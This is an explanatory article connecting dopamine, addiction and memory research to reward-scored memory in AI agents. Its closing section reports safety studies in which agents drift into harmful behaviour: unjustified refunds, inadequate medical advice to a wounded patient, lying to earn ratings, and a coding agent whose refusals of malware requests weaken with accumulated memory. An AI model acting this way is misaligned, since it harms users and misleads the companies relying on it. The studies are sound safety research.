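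Recovery after withdrawal helps with this problem. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually resolved once patients stopped the agonist. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so a fixed trait such as family history cannot explain the improvement. But this still isn't a trial, and people tend to stop a drug when things are at their worst and some improvement is likely anyway. A worried family may also take away the credit cards in the same week. *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson's Disease* warns that stopping can also cause a withdrawal syndrome and worsen control of movement.

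The disease alone probably does not cause the excess. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes 103 untreated patients, of whom 18 screened positive for at least one disorder, about the same share as among healthy people. None met the full diagnostic criteria. These results, the effect of dose and the recovery after withdrawal together make a strong case that agonists cause many of the disorders, even without a trial.

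How dopamine agonists cause compulsions is less clear. An agonist acts on dopamine receptors whether or not anything good has happened, so it may hide the dip in dopamine that normally follows a loss. A gambler's learned value for the slot machine would then never fall as it should. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, instead favour the explanation that the dopamine system of vulnerable patients becomes too reactive. They cite a scanning study in which patients looked at pictures related to addiction after taking L-dopa. Dopamine in the striatum rose more in patients with compulsions than in the others. On either account, a drug can change what people pursue without giving them any new experience of casinos or shops.

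### An error that never falls to zero

Addiction has a more exact explanation in terms of prediction errors. Normally, as *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* explains, learning stops once the error reaches zero. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs prevent this. They raise dopamine chemically, and no amount of expectation can cancel that part of the signal. If D stands for the drug's direct effect, the error becomes

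$$\delta = \max\,[\,r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}) + D,\; D\,]$$

The error is therefore never smaller than D. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1, D is 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5 and nothing follows the drug. The learned value rises from 0 to 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05 over the first three uses. The value of sugar with the same reward would level off at 1. The drug's value rises by 0.1 with every further use, so it is above 11 after a hundred more and should eventually exceed that of anything else in the person's life.

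Several findings contradict this. Under Redish's equation, a drug produces a prediction error even when a cue already predicts it, so an added cue should also gain value and blocking should not occur. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* notes that blocking does occur with drugs. The paper also notes that earlier models of this kind predict that punishment right after a drug has no effect, even on a new user. Animals become indifferent to punishment only after prolonged drug use.

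*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that rats preferred saccharin-sweetened water to cocaine when offered a choice, although cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum far more. Robinson and Berridge say that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. These findings would also be hard to explain if a drug's value grew with every dose.

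Researchers disagree about whether addiction weakens or strengthens dopamine signals. *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* describes the error signal in addiction as blunted, so that users take more to get the same feeling. Much of the evidence for a weakened dopamine system comes from scans that show fewer D2 receptors. Robinson and Berridge reply that this loss may result from heavy drug use, and that researchers should not expect to see an overreaction to drug cues in a laboratory with no drug paraphernalia in sight.

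The strict version of Redish's account is therefore wrong, though drugs may still distort learned values in a more limited way. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) suggests that the brain stores values at several levels, from abstract plans down to habits. In this model, chronic drug use inflates the drug's value at the level of habit while its abstract value stays low, so a person can judge the drug to be bad and still take it.

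### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Robinson and Berridge distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on behaviour, from liking, the pleasure the reward gives. They argue that dopamine produces wanting but not liking. In some people, repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system, so that it reacts more and more strongly to drug cues. In Redish's model the stored value is wrong, but in this account a person may predict quite accurately how little pleasure the drug will give and still feel an overwhelming pull towards it.

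The theory began with rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in their striatum. They never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths. After taste-aversion training, they gaped at the same taste in disgust, so at least one kind of learned value can change with almost no dopamine. People with Parkinson's disease also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

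Wanting can also grow without liking. In a ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol problem reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In a more extreme case, researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave mild but painful shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

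Some wanting seems to be unconscious. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

The effect of uncertainty also suggests that the pull of a cue is not simply a learned value. A cue that precedes food half the time has half the expected reward of a cue that always does, but Robinson and Berridge report that rats find the uncertain cue more attractive. If people respond the same way, this may help explain the appeal of gambling.

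*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory "useful, but incomplete" and argues that people with addiction also lack a normal brake on frustrated motivation. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal and weak self-control contribute to addiction. They reject the view that people with addiction act on habit alone, because someone who has to find money and a dealer every day is solving new problems.

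Many people with addiction sincerely wish to quit, which shows that human values differ from both wanting and liking. A smoker can crave a cigarette, enjoy it and still wish not to be a smoker. Keramati and Gutkin call such behaviour a "self-described mistake", because people's drug choices conflict with the value they report. Robinson and Berridge describe a compulsion that works through choice. People can resist it many times, and change their behaviour in response to threats or incentives, but few can resist every time.

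This is good evidence that strong reward learning can drive people towards something they reject on reflection, but it does not show that the rejection comes from outside reward learning. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the drug's low abstract value is also learned, and the wish to quit might reflect what the person has learned about losing a job or a marriage. Not everyone rejects what they pursue, since some people who drink heavily like drinking and have no wish to stop.

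### Learning without remembering

People with amnesia can acquire a preference without knowing where it came from. In 1993 Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio described a man they called Boswell, who had lost both hippocampi and much of the surrounding tissue. For several days, one person treated him kindly, another unpleasantly and a third neutrally. He later recognised none of them, but when he had to choose between their photographs, he picked the kind person far more often than chance. Emotions can outlast memories too. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which negative feelings lingered longer in patients with hippocampal damage than in other people.

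How well patients with damaged memory learn from reward depends partly on when it arrives. Foerde, Race and colleagues (2013), in *A Role for the Medial Temporal Lobe in Feedback-Driven Learning*, tested people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, the region that includes the hippocampus. The patients learned normally when they found out immediately whether a choice was right, but struggled when they found out several seconds later.

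Patients with Parkinson's disease show the opposite pattern. *Instrumental learning in social interactions* describes an experiment in which they learned poorly from immediate feedback and normally from delayed feedback. In healthy volunteers, immediate feedback produced more activity in the ventral striatum, and delayed feedback more in the hippocampus. Difficulty alone would not explain why each group has trouble with the task the other can do, so the brain probably has two ways to learn from an outcome. An eligibility trace in the striatum could fade within seconds, after which the learner would need a memory of what it chose.

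The roles of the two systems overlap. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that they share mechanisms and that brain-wave recordings contain prediction errors for both immediate and delayed feedback. In *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia*, Palombo, Patt and colleagues (2021) cite scans in which the hippocampus was active during gradual, trial-and-error learning about reward, which is usually attributed to the striatum.

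A scan can't show whether learning needs the activity it records, and studies of patients have had mixed results. In one task, by Hopkins and colleagues, people learned which ice cream various Mr Potato Head characters preferred, and heard coins drop into a tip jar when they answered correctly. Patients with amnesia did worse than other people. But the right answer depended on several facial features at once, so the patients may have had trouble combining the features rather than learning from the reward.

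### Moral judgement with a damaged hippocampus

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of events after a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who described him as altruistic and courteous, with high moral standards in his own conduct. He was glad that what doctors learned from his case had helped other people. These are anecdotes, and nobody tested his values thoroughly, but they suggest that a person can keep their values after losing the ability to store new events.

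McCormick and colleagues tested five men with damage confined to the hippocampus and eleven healthy men. Each answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. In 13 of these, the only way to save several lives was to harm someone directly. In one, a submarine captain must decide whether to shoot a dying crew member so that the oxygen lasts for the others. The patients approved of the harmful act in 33.8% of these cases, while the healthy men approved in 65%.

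The groups answered alike in the other situations. None of the patients would leave a bleeding man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats, and hardly any of the healthy men would. The patients said they answered the hard dilemmas from a gut feeling against hurting anyone. Most of the healthy men had the same feeling, but they also pictured the scene in detail and thought about the people who would live.

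McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not easily imagine the better future the harmful act would bring, so their first reaction determined their answers. Skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, only partly supports this, because the patients' responses were higher in the hard dilemmas but also in a question about harvesting turnips. The study also had only five patients. An earlier study by Carl Craver and colleagues found no such tendency in people with amnesia, but it asked what was morally acceptable rather than what the person would do, and its patients had damage beyond the hippocampus.

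The difference, if real, may not reflect a change in values. Both groups cared about the person they would have to harm and about the lives they could save, but the patients gave less weight to the lives saved when they had to imagine them. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, seems to affect moral reactions more directly. In an earlier study, patients with this damage approved of the harmful act in 70.5% of the hard dilemmas. They also hardly change their opinion of a person after learning that the person has done something wrong, whereas patients with hippocampal damage change theirs more than healthy people do.

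All of this evidence comes from people who became ill as adults, after they had acquired their values. It does not show whether a child without a hippocampus, or with an altered dopamine system, would come to care about the same things.

### The same damage in an agent

Boswell could not remember the events but kept the preference. The shop's agent differs from his brain because deleting one of its records also deletes that record's score. A value network is more like Boswell, because it keeps its learned values even if an engineer empties its replay buffer.

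If a dopamine agonist works by hiding losses from the patient, a similar fault in an AI value store would be a reward signal that no longer registers failures. Records that led to bad outcomes would keep their high scores, so the agent would go on using them, and the file would contain nothing equivalent to a gambler's wish to stop.

Deleting the whole file would leave the frozen language model unchanged, including any tendency towards honesty that it acquired in training. In that one respect the agent is like H.M., whose standards of conduct did not depend on remembering the previous day. But a high-scoring record of a lie in the file may lead the model to deceive a customer when it would otherwise have told the truth.

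## Tests of value stores, replay and internal value signals in AI

Engineers can test whether a borrowed mechanism helps an AI agent by removing it and measuring how much worse the agent does. They can do this more cleanly than neuroscientists can with rats or patients, because two agents can be identical except for one part. The results are mainly evidence about whether the mechanism is useful.

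Replay was the first of these mechanisms shown to work on a large scale, initially in DeepMind's Atari program, a deep Q-network, and then in prioritised replay, which replays moves with large prediction errors more often. Both use stored moves only to train a value network. Neural Episodic Control, which DeepMind published in 2017, uses the store itself to help make decisions. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that attach a value estimate directly to each memory entry. Agents with a scored file do the same, but use a frozen language model instead of a game-playing network.

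### Choosing records by score

Zhang and colleagues' system, MemRL, is the fullest test of such a file. Like the shop agent's records, each of its records contains a request (the intent), what the agent did (the experience) and a learned score (the utility). A separate program turns each intent into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers.

When a new request arrives, the agent first sets aside all records whose intent is not similar enough, and keeps a handful of the closest. If no record passes, the model works without any memory. The agent then ranks the remaining candidates by a mix of similarity and score:

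$$\text{rank} = (1-w)\times\text{similarity} + w\times Q$$

The number w sets how much the score counts. Before combining similarity and score, the agent rescales each to the number of standard deviations a record lies above or below the average candidate. Suppose w is 0.5 and a customer writes about a cracked kettle. The record on return labels is 0.2 above average in similarity and 1.2 above in score, so its rank is 0.7. The gift-wrap record is closer in wording, at 1.0 above average in similarity, but 0.8 below in score, so its rank is only 0.1.

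The model reads the top records and attempts the task. The agent then uses the running average described earlier to move the score of every record the model read towards the reward. It also has the frozen model summarise the attempt as a new record, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

Zhang and colleagues ran MemRL ten times through each of five sets of tasks, which covered programming, operating-system commands, databases, simulated household chores and very hard exam questions. On average, MemRL solved 79.8% of the tasks at least once, compared with 76.0% for MemP, the next-best method. MemP also distils past attempts into procedures, but it selects them by fixed rules instead of learned scores. On tasks that the agents had not seen while building their memories, MemRL solved 79.4% and MemP solved 76.6%.

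The 3.8-point lead in the first test needs careful interpretation, because repeated attempts can raise the share of tasks "solved at least once" even without learning. The same models solved 74.3% of the tasks when they had ten attempts and no memory. The success rate on the tenth run alone avoids this problem, and MemRL led on that measure by a similar margin, 77.2% to 73.6%. The size of the lead also depends on the rival system. On the household chores, MemRL beat MemP by 6.2 points but Mem0, another memory system, by only 1.2.

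Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the system at a time. Choosing records by an equal mix of similarity and score worked best. With similarity alone, the agent kept choosing records that looked relevant but didn't help, and too much weight on the score made its results erratic. Three records in the model's input worked better than one or five. Removing the similarity filter and the rescaling made the agent fail more often at tasks it had previously solved.

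In one of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues limited each task to records of the agent's own earlier attempts at that same task. On the operating-system tasks, cumulative success fell from 80.4% to 71.4%, so records from other tasks had helped. On the exam questions, cumulative success was 61.0% with the restriction and 60.6% without it. Those questions have little in common, so a record about one is of no use for the next. A scored file is therefore well suited to work where similar requests recur, such as in a shop whose customers keep asking for the same few things.

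MemRL's main assumption is a stable mix of tasks, which the proof that its scores settle down requires. A benchmark that repeats the same tasks ten times fits this assumption better than the shop, which may get gift orders in December and returns in January. If the agent retrieves a good record about gifts for a few January complaints, the record's score will drop. MemRL always takes the top-ranked records, so it may then stop choosing this one, and a record that the model never reads gets no new outcomes to correct its score. The record may still be near the bottom the next December.

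### Crediting the ancestors of a record

In MemRL, a record earns credit only when the model reads it. Suppose the model reads an old record on return labels while writing a better one, then uses the better one to resolve a hundred complaints. The old record gets no credit for those complaints. Liao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MemRL, changed the system so that the old record can get credit too.

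Their agent notes which records the model had read when it wrote each new one, and so builds up a family tree of records. After a task, it calculates an error for every record that the model read:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(\text{new}) - Q$$

Here Q(new) is the score of the record the model has just written, and it starts at the average score of that record's parents. Including Q(new) restores the term that MemRL drops from the full prediction error, although the next state is now a new memory instead of a later moment in the task. The agent then passes part of the error up the tree, and a record d generations back receives the fraction (γλ)^d. If γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, a parent gets 45% of the correction and a grandparent 20%. Eligibility traces gave the same fractions to places B and A on the rat's track, but here the credit fades with each generation instead of with time, so a parent written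 a year ago still gets 45%.

On five sets of interactive tasks, MemQ succeeded on 56.2% of new tasks, compared with 53.7% for MemP, 53.2% for MemRL and 48.5% for the same models without memory. It led the best rival by less than one point on each of three sets of multiple-choice questions, probably because procedures learned from earlier tasks help little with self-contained questions.

Liao and colleagues then removed the new parts from the system. Without credit for ancestors, success on new programming problems fell by 8.6 percentage points. It fell by only 5.7 points when they also removed the Q(new) term, so that term seems to contribute little by itself. The versions ranked in the same order on two other sets of tasks. But the percentages for the programming set are all consistent with a test of just 35 problems. If the test was that small, the drops were only three problems and two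 problems, respectively.

MemQ does not solve the problem in the kettle case, because the family tree shows which records were in the model's input but not whether the model used them. If the gift-wrap record was in the input when the complaint was resolved, it shares the credit, and under MemQ, so do its ancestors. The agent sometimes chooses records at random, which gives a record with an undeservedly low score a chance to recover.

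### MemRL in other tests

MemRL did less well in these later comparisons than in the original one. On the data-science tasks that Liao and colleagues used, it succeeded on 42.5% of new tasks, slightly less than the 44.0% the model achieved without memory.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, provides a more independent test by comparing its method with its own version of MemRL. In the hardest of its puzzles, an agent has to drop a ball onto a simulated catapult so that another ball flies to a target. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of new catapult puzzles without memory of earlier ones. It solved 62.9% when it could retrieve past attempts by similarity alone, but only 49% with MemRL, which also put more text into the model's input. The paper also tested ten other combinations of task and model, with tasks including Mastermind,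 logic puzzles and the discovery of physical laws. MemRL did worse than retrieval by similarity in six of them, and worse than no memory in two.

| Test | No memory | Retrieval by similarity | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, new tasks (average of four sets) | 70.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| MemQ comparison, new tasks (average of five sets) | 48.5 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Amherst, catapult puzzles | 11 | 62.9 | 49 |
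| Amherst, ten other settings (simple average) | 53.0 | 60.5 | 58.4 |

All figures are percentages, but the last row mixes success rates with marks for explanation quality. In every row, having some memory was better on average than having none. Some testers found that learned scores added a further benefit, while others did not.

The Amherst team had no reason to tune MemRL as carefully as its inventors did, but it also had no reason to favour plain retrieval, which was another rival to its own method. The tasks may explain more of the difference. In some catapult puzzles, moving the ball by a hundredth of a unit turns a hit into a miss, so an attempt that solved one puzzle can mislead the agent on the next, and its average reward is a poor guide to whether it will work there. The team's own method, which uses short general rules instead of whole attempts, solved 82.7%. One such rule is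 to try the midpoint when a small change in position has a huge effect. The method also ranks these rules by reward, so the result isn't evidence against using reward scores in general.

The fairest test of the scores keeps the same records and changes only how the agent ranks them. Liao and colleagues ran this test with MemQ on the programming problems. Ranking by similarity gave 42.9%, ranking by score 45.7%, and a mix of the two 51.4%. On this evidence, learned scores are modestly useful when tasks resemble one another, and much of the benefit of such a file comes from its text.

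### Learning how to tidy a memory

The text itself can be improved while the agent is idle. In Ye and colleagues' Auto-Dreamer system, a writer model adds notes after each task without checking them against older ones. After every eight or ten tasks, a second model, the consolidator, gathers the new notes and any older ones the agent consulted during those tasks. It can look up transcripts of the original tasks. It then writes new notes that replace the whole group, so anything it leaves out disappears from the agent's working memory.

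During training, Ye and colleagues rewarded the consolidator for the later success of an agent that had only the new notes, and added a bonus for notes that contributed to that success. To calculate the bonus, they hid a random share of the notes and measured how far the agent's success fell. If two notes give the same advice, hiding one makes little difference, so duplicates add almost nothing to the bonus. A harmful note reduces the bonus, because the agent does better without it. This is close to what the kettle case requires, but the credit goes to the set of notes as a whole, and the agent has to repeat tasks with notes missing.

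An untrained consolidator shrank the memory to between a sixth and an eleventh of its size. Ye and colleagues then trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld. Training raised success from 31.4% to 41.1% on the ScienceWorld experiments, from 46.6% to 52.3% on a set of web-navigation tasks, and from 59.2% to 60.2% on household chores. The benefit therefore carried over to other kinds of task, but the large lead over rival systems did not, as two rivals reached 52.0% on the web tasks.

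In two examples, the trained consolidator replaced specific details with general advice, which helped one agent and hurt another. The first agent had to put a living thing in the red box in the kitchen. Its unconsolidated notes contained instructions to use a blue box in the living room and a green box in the bathroom, which had been right in earlier tasks, and it failed. The consolidated notes contained instructions to use whichever box the task named and to look for living things outside or in the greenhouse, and with these the agent finished in six steps. The second agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced the locations of both objects with general advice about examining things, and the agent kept returning to the wrong desk. The untrained consolidator had kept the locations.

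The theory of complementary learning systems suggests fixing this by keeping the particular event available alongside the general pattern. Auto-Dreamer keeps its old transcripts, but only the consolidator may read them. An agent that could also read them might have found the clock.

Despite its name, the system does nothing like hippocampal replay. The consolidator reads old transcripts but does not correct a value at each step as it goes through them, and the model that acts stays frozen. The result does resemble that of consolidation in the brain, because the system's notes most often combine about five earlier notes and keep what they have in common.

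### Sleep for a language model

Other researchers want the language model itself to change overnight. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) compare current models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition H.M. had. A language model keeps what it learned in training but loses what is in its current input when the session ends.

Behrouz and colleagues use a network in which some layers update often and others rarely, and they give it two stages of sleep, the first meant to correspond to slow-wave sleep. In this stage, before new learning overwrites a fast layer, the system unlocks unused weights in a slower layer and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one had learned. In part of this training, the smaller network generates a text, and the larger one is given only the beginning and rewarded for continuing it in much the same way.

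The second stage, "dreaming", corresponds to REM sleep. The model uses reinforcement learning to produce practice material for itself, mostly about what it has learned recently. The system also switches on randomly chosen parts of the network that don't normally work together, which is meant to help the model connect different areas of knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues report that experiments on absorbing new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and learning continually support the value of sleep.

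This is closer to the theory of complementary learning systems than tidying a text file is, because knowledge moves from a fast store into slowly changing weights. But the model rehearses text it has generated instead of replaying particular events, and new weights help protect what it already knew. Replay in people isn't always a faithful copy either, as the volunteers who mentally reordered objects showed. The first stage also doesn't assign credit for outcomes, because its reward measures only agreement with the earlier version of the model.

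### Which part of a dreaming agent forgets

DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner unrelated to Auto-Dreamer, uses genuine replay. Its world model trains on a replay buffer and learns to predict what will happen next and what reward will follow. An actor then trains on 15-step sequences that the world model generates, while a critic estimates their value.

When such an agent learns several tasks in sequence, it tends to forget the earlier ones. Researchers have mostly tried to prevent this by protecting the world model, on the assumption that good behaviour will follow. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tests that assumption in small grid worlds, where the agent has to find keys, cross rooms and avoid lava. The agent learned four tasks one after another and kept every experience in its buffer. In all three runs, it retained three tasks but largely forgot the same fourth one,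 a maze of walls with gaps to pass through. Its average return on that task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6.

The experimenters then examined the parts of the agent separately. The world model's reward predictions for the task the agent could no longer perform still distinguished success from failure as well as they had when the task was new. The critic's estimates for old tasks had risen slightly. So the agent still had accurate learned values for situations in which it no longer knew how to act.

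To confirm this, they froze the world model and tried two ways of reteaching the actor the lost task, using only imagined sequences. With the agent's usual reinforcement learning, none of the three runs recovered within 20,000 updates. One reached a return of 0.84 before falling to 0.38, and another fell to zero and damaged a second task. In the other method, the actor produced a batch of imagined attempts, the frozen world model and critic scored them, and the actor learned to imitate the best quarter. All three runs recovered, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates.

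When the agent did some of this imitation during its ordinary training, it retained all four tasks in all three runs, and later all eight tasks of a longer sequence. Imitating real successes from the buffer also kept performance above the pass mark and used less computation per update. The imagined attempts gave a return 0.13 higher on the hardest task, perhaps because they started from the actor's current policy.

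Learned values can be accurate for real situations and still mislead an agent that uses them to judge imagined ones. In a task with lava, almost every imagined attempt ended within the 15 steps, but the first grading rule kept adding expected value after the end. As a result, between 10% and 38% of the attempts that the actor imitated had walked into the lava. On longer tasks, one attempted correction ranked attempts with only a predicted reward above those that had reached one. The rule that worked gives rewards the agent reaches in imagination priority over any estimate of what might come later.

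Each experiment had three runs with a small network in very simple worlds, and the experimenters make no claim about larger ones. They set their predictions and pass marks in advance and report the predictions that failed. Their agent is the closest of these offline systems to biological replay because it uses stored experience and simulated sequences to change its weights. However, the replay that restored the lost task worked by rehearsing good behaviour, and the agent used values only to choose what to rehearse. This better fits the view that replay preserves what an animal would otherwise lose than the view that it spreads credit back from a reward.

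### Value and error signals inside a language model

In the systems described so far, engineers built the value store into the agent. A language model might also form something like one during training. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this in models that solve mathematical problems, and called the units they found "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". Each unit is one number in the long list that a layer of the network passes to the next, not a biological cell.

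To find the value units, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from a layer's numbers whether the model would get the answer right. They used temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the units the probe relied on least, a few at a time. The probe's accuracy hardly fell until less than 1% of the units were left, and these remaining units are the value units.

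The probe's predictions are only moderately accurate before the model begins its answer, but they improve by the end of it. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probe assigns the higher value to the right one more than 80% of the time in most tests. The most important value units are largely the same across different sets of problems, and they overlap more than chance would predict between two models trained from a common base.

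Xu and colleagues point out that a forecast of success or failure is one number, so a few units could in principle carry it. This makes it less remarkable that so few units are enough. A probe can also find information that the model itself never uses.

Xu and colleagues therefore disabled value units in a model that normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematical problems. Setting the top 1% of value units in a single layer to zero cut accuracy to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6% on average, and zeroing units picked out by a probe trained to predict the next word did no harm either. The damage was greatest in tasks that require reasoning. Zeroing the value units in one layer lowered accuracy by 40 points on school mathematics, but raised it by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and lowered it by 3.0 on another.

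This shows that the model needs these units to reason, but not that it needs them because they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They note that another probe might select other units, and that some of the selected units may simply have unusually large numbers, on which much of the network could depend. The contrast with factual recall doesn't rule this out. If the damage gave each reasoning step a 1% chance of going wrong, a one-step answer would still be right 99% of the time, but a 100-step solution would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

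To find the dopamine units, Xu and colleagues divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution many times from the end of each one. If 4 out of 10 completions are right before a paragraph and 9 out of 10 are right after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, ignoring the discount. They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's internal numbers and again found that a small set of units was enough. They trained it only on paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3, so the finding concerns large errors.

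In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model starts out unlikely to solve the problem, and a dopamine unit peaks when the model finds the crucial step and again when it reaches the key result. In another, the model starts with good prospects, and the unit dips just as the model makes a logical mistake. When Xu and colleagues zeroed the value units in earlier layers, the dopamine units in later layers no longer predicted the errors. Zeroing random units had little effect on the dopamine units.

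These patterns look like the bursts and dips recorded in monkeys. But the evidence for dopamine as a teaching signal includes experiments as well as recordings. In Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment, artificial bursts changed the rats' later behavior.

Nothing comparable has been shown for the units in a language model. The model's weights are fixed while it solves a problem, so a peak in a dopamine unit cannot change any learned value the model will use on later problems. The weights change during training, but the training program calculates those changes from outside the network, and there is no evidence that it uses signals from these units. The errors came from the researchers, who had to run each solution many times to measure them. A unit might also respond to something that merely accompanies progress, such as the model writing down a key equation.

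Xu and colleagues still found uses for the units. The value units can help predict how likely the model is to succeed before it starts writing. The dopamine units can score the steps of a solution as it develops, so that a search program can drop poor lines of reasoning and continue good ones. Here the error signal affects what the model does next, which is more like the direct effect of dopamine on behaviour that Hennig and colleagues described in animals than dopamine's role in learning.

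Researchers could adapt the blocking experiment to test whether the dopamine units drive learning. They could artificially raise the units' activity just after the model tries a particular method, while its weights are free to change, and later check whether it now predicts better results from that method and chooses it more often. If the weights were frozen, any effect would end with the session unless the agent wrote something about it into its file.

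## Safety tests of agents whose memory is selected by reward

An agent can solve more tasks as its memory fills up and still behave worse, for instance by agreeing to requests it used to refuse. Research teams have found that this often happens, even when nobody has tampered with the memory and every stored experience is harmless. The cause was the reward in some experiments, and in others it was how the agent assigned credit or chose which records to read. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

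### Shortcuts that had earned success

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when an agent learns from its own experience and drifts into harmful behaviour that nobody intended. In one set-up, called static, they wrote the agent's memories by hand for 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a new request, six past interactions (three successes and three failures) and a list of how often each available action had led to success. In customer service, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. The list is a small value store, because it gives the average past reward of each action.

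The researchers tested seven language models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judging the replies. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini most often, so the Gemini judge doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies. In one medical case, Gemini offered a patient with a gunshot wound only reassurance and deep breathing.

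Without a memory, none of the models gave an unsafe reply. The true rate may be higher, because under the published instructions, the automated judge decides whether the agent's memory led it to an inappropriate decision. If the judge answered the same question about runs without memory, it could hardly say yes. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with contaminated memories, does support the direction of the effect, as it also reports significantly higher safety scores when agents work without memory. The 60% does not estimate how often real agents go wrong, since Shao and colleagues built a tempting shortcut into every case.

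In the dynamic set-up, one agent played a customer and made a request, a second chose an action and replied, and a third rated the reply. The rating and comments then went into the second agent's memory. Shao and colleagues ran this for 100 rounds in the customer-service scenario, using the model Qwen2.5-72B, and gave the second agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and after that it linked refunds with high ratings.

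A single episode can have this effect because the agent reads its past successes individually, as in the episodic control that Lengyel and Dayan proposed for the hippocampus. One episode would have moved a running average only part of the way. An animal that repeats whatever worked last time also risks copying a lucky success. This curve is only suggestive evidence that such collapses are typically sudden, because it comes from one model in one scenario and each of the ten test requests counts for 10 percentage points.

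The agent assigned credit correctly here, because the refund did bring the high rating. It also retrieved a relevant success. The fault was in the reward, which measured whether the customer was pleased, not whether the refund was justified. The rating instructions that Shao and colleagues publish for the dynamic set-up are even cruder. A simulated customer asks for a feature that a drone lacks and gives a high score only if the seller lies about it. An agent that learned to lie under those instructions would have learned exactly what the reward measured. Such an experiment shows how quickly memory can spread the effects of a bad reward, but it doesn't show that memory causes bad behavior when the reward is sound.

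People can also pursue what their reward system favours while rejecting it on reflection, as many people with addictions do. The frozen language model may provide a weak form of that reflection. When Shao and colleagues instructed the model to treat the memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate in the static cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The model evidently had some grounds for a better decision, but it still followed the record of past success in about half the cases.

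### Refusals that fade with harmless experience

The same team tested a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and condensed its attempts into strategies. The researchers then asked it for 160 malicious programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies but only 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of requests probably produced irrelevant or incomplete code, which the judge, GPT-4o, graded separately.

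The strategies came from repairing software, not writing malware. However, the agent's input was also longer and now included advice to learn from earlier successes. Either change might have weakened the refusals. The reminder to treat memories as references helped here too, but restored the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven frozen models a memory built only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The agent retrieved the three most relevant experiences for each new task, and the researchers measured how often it carried out harmful requests. The table gives simple averages over the seven models for tests in which the memory was complete before the test began.

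| Safety test | Harmful tasks carried out without memory | With memory of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web browser) | 47.1% | 59.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks only) | 48.8% | 52.2% |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | 22.5% | 30.2% |

The rate rose for every model on every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best record on BrowserART, but its rate still rose from 17% to 23%. When the memory grew during use, most of the increase came early. The rates then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

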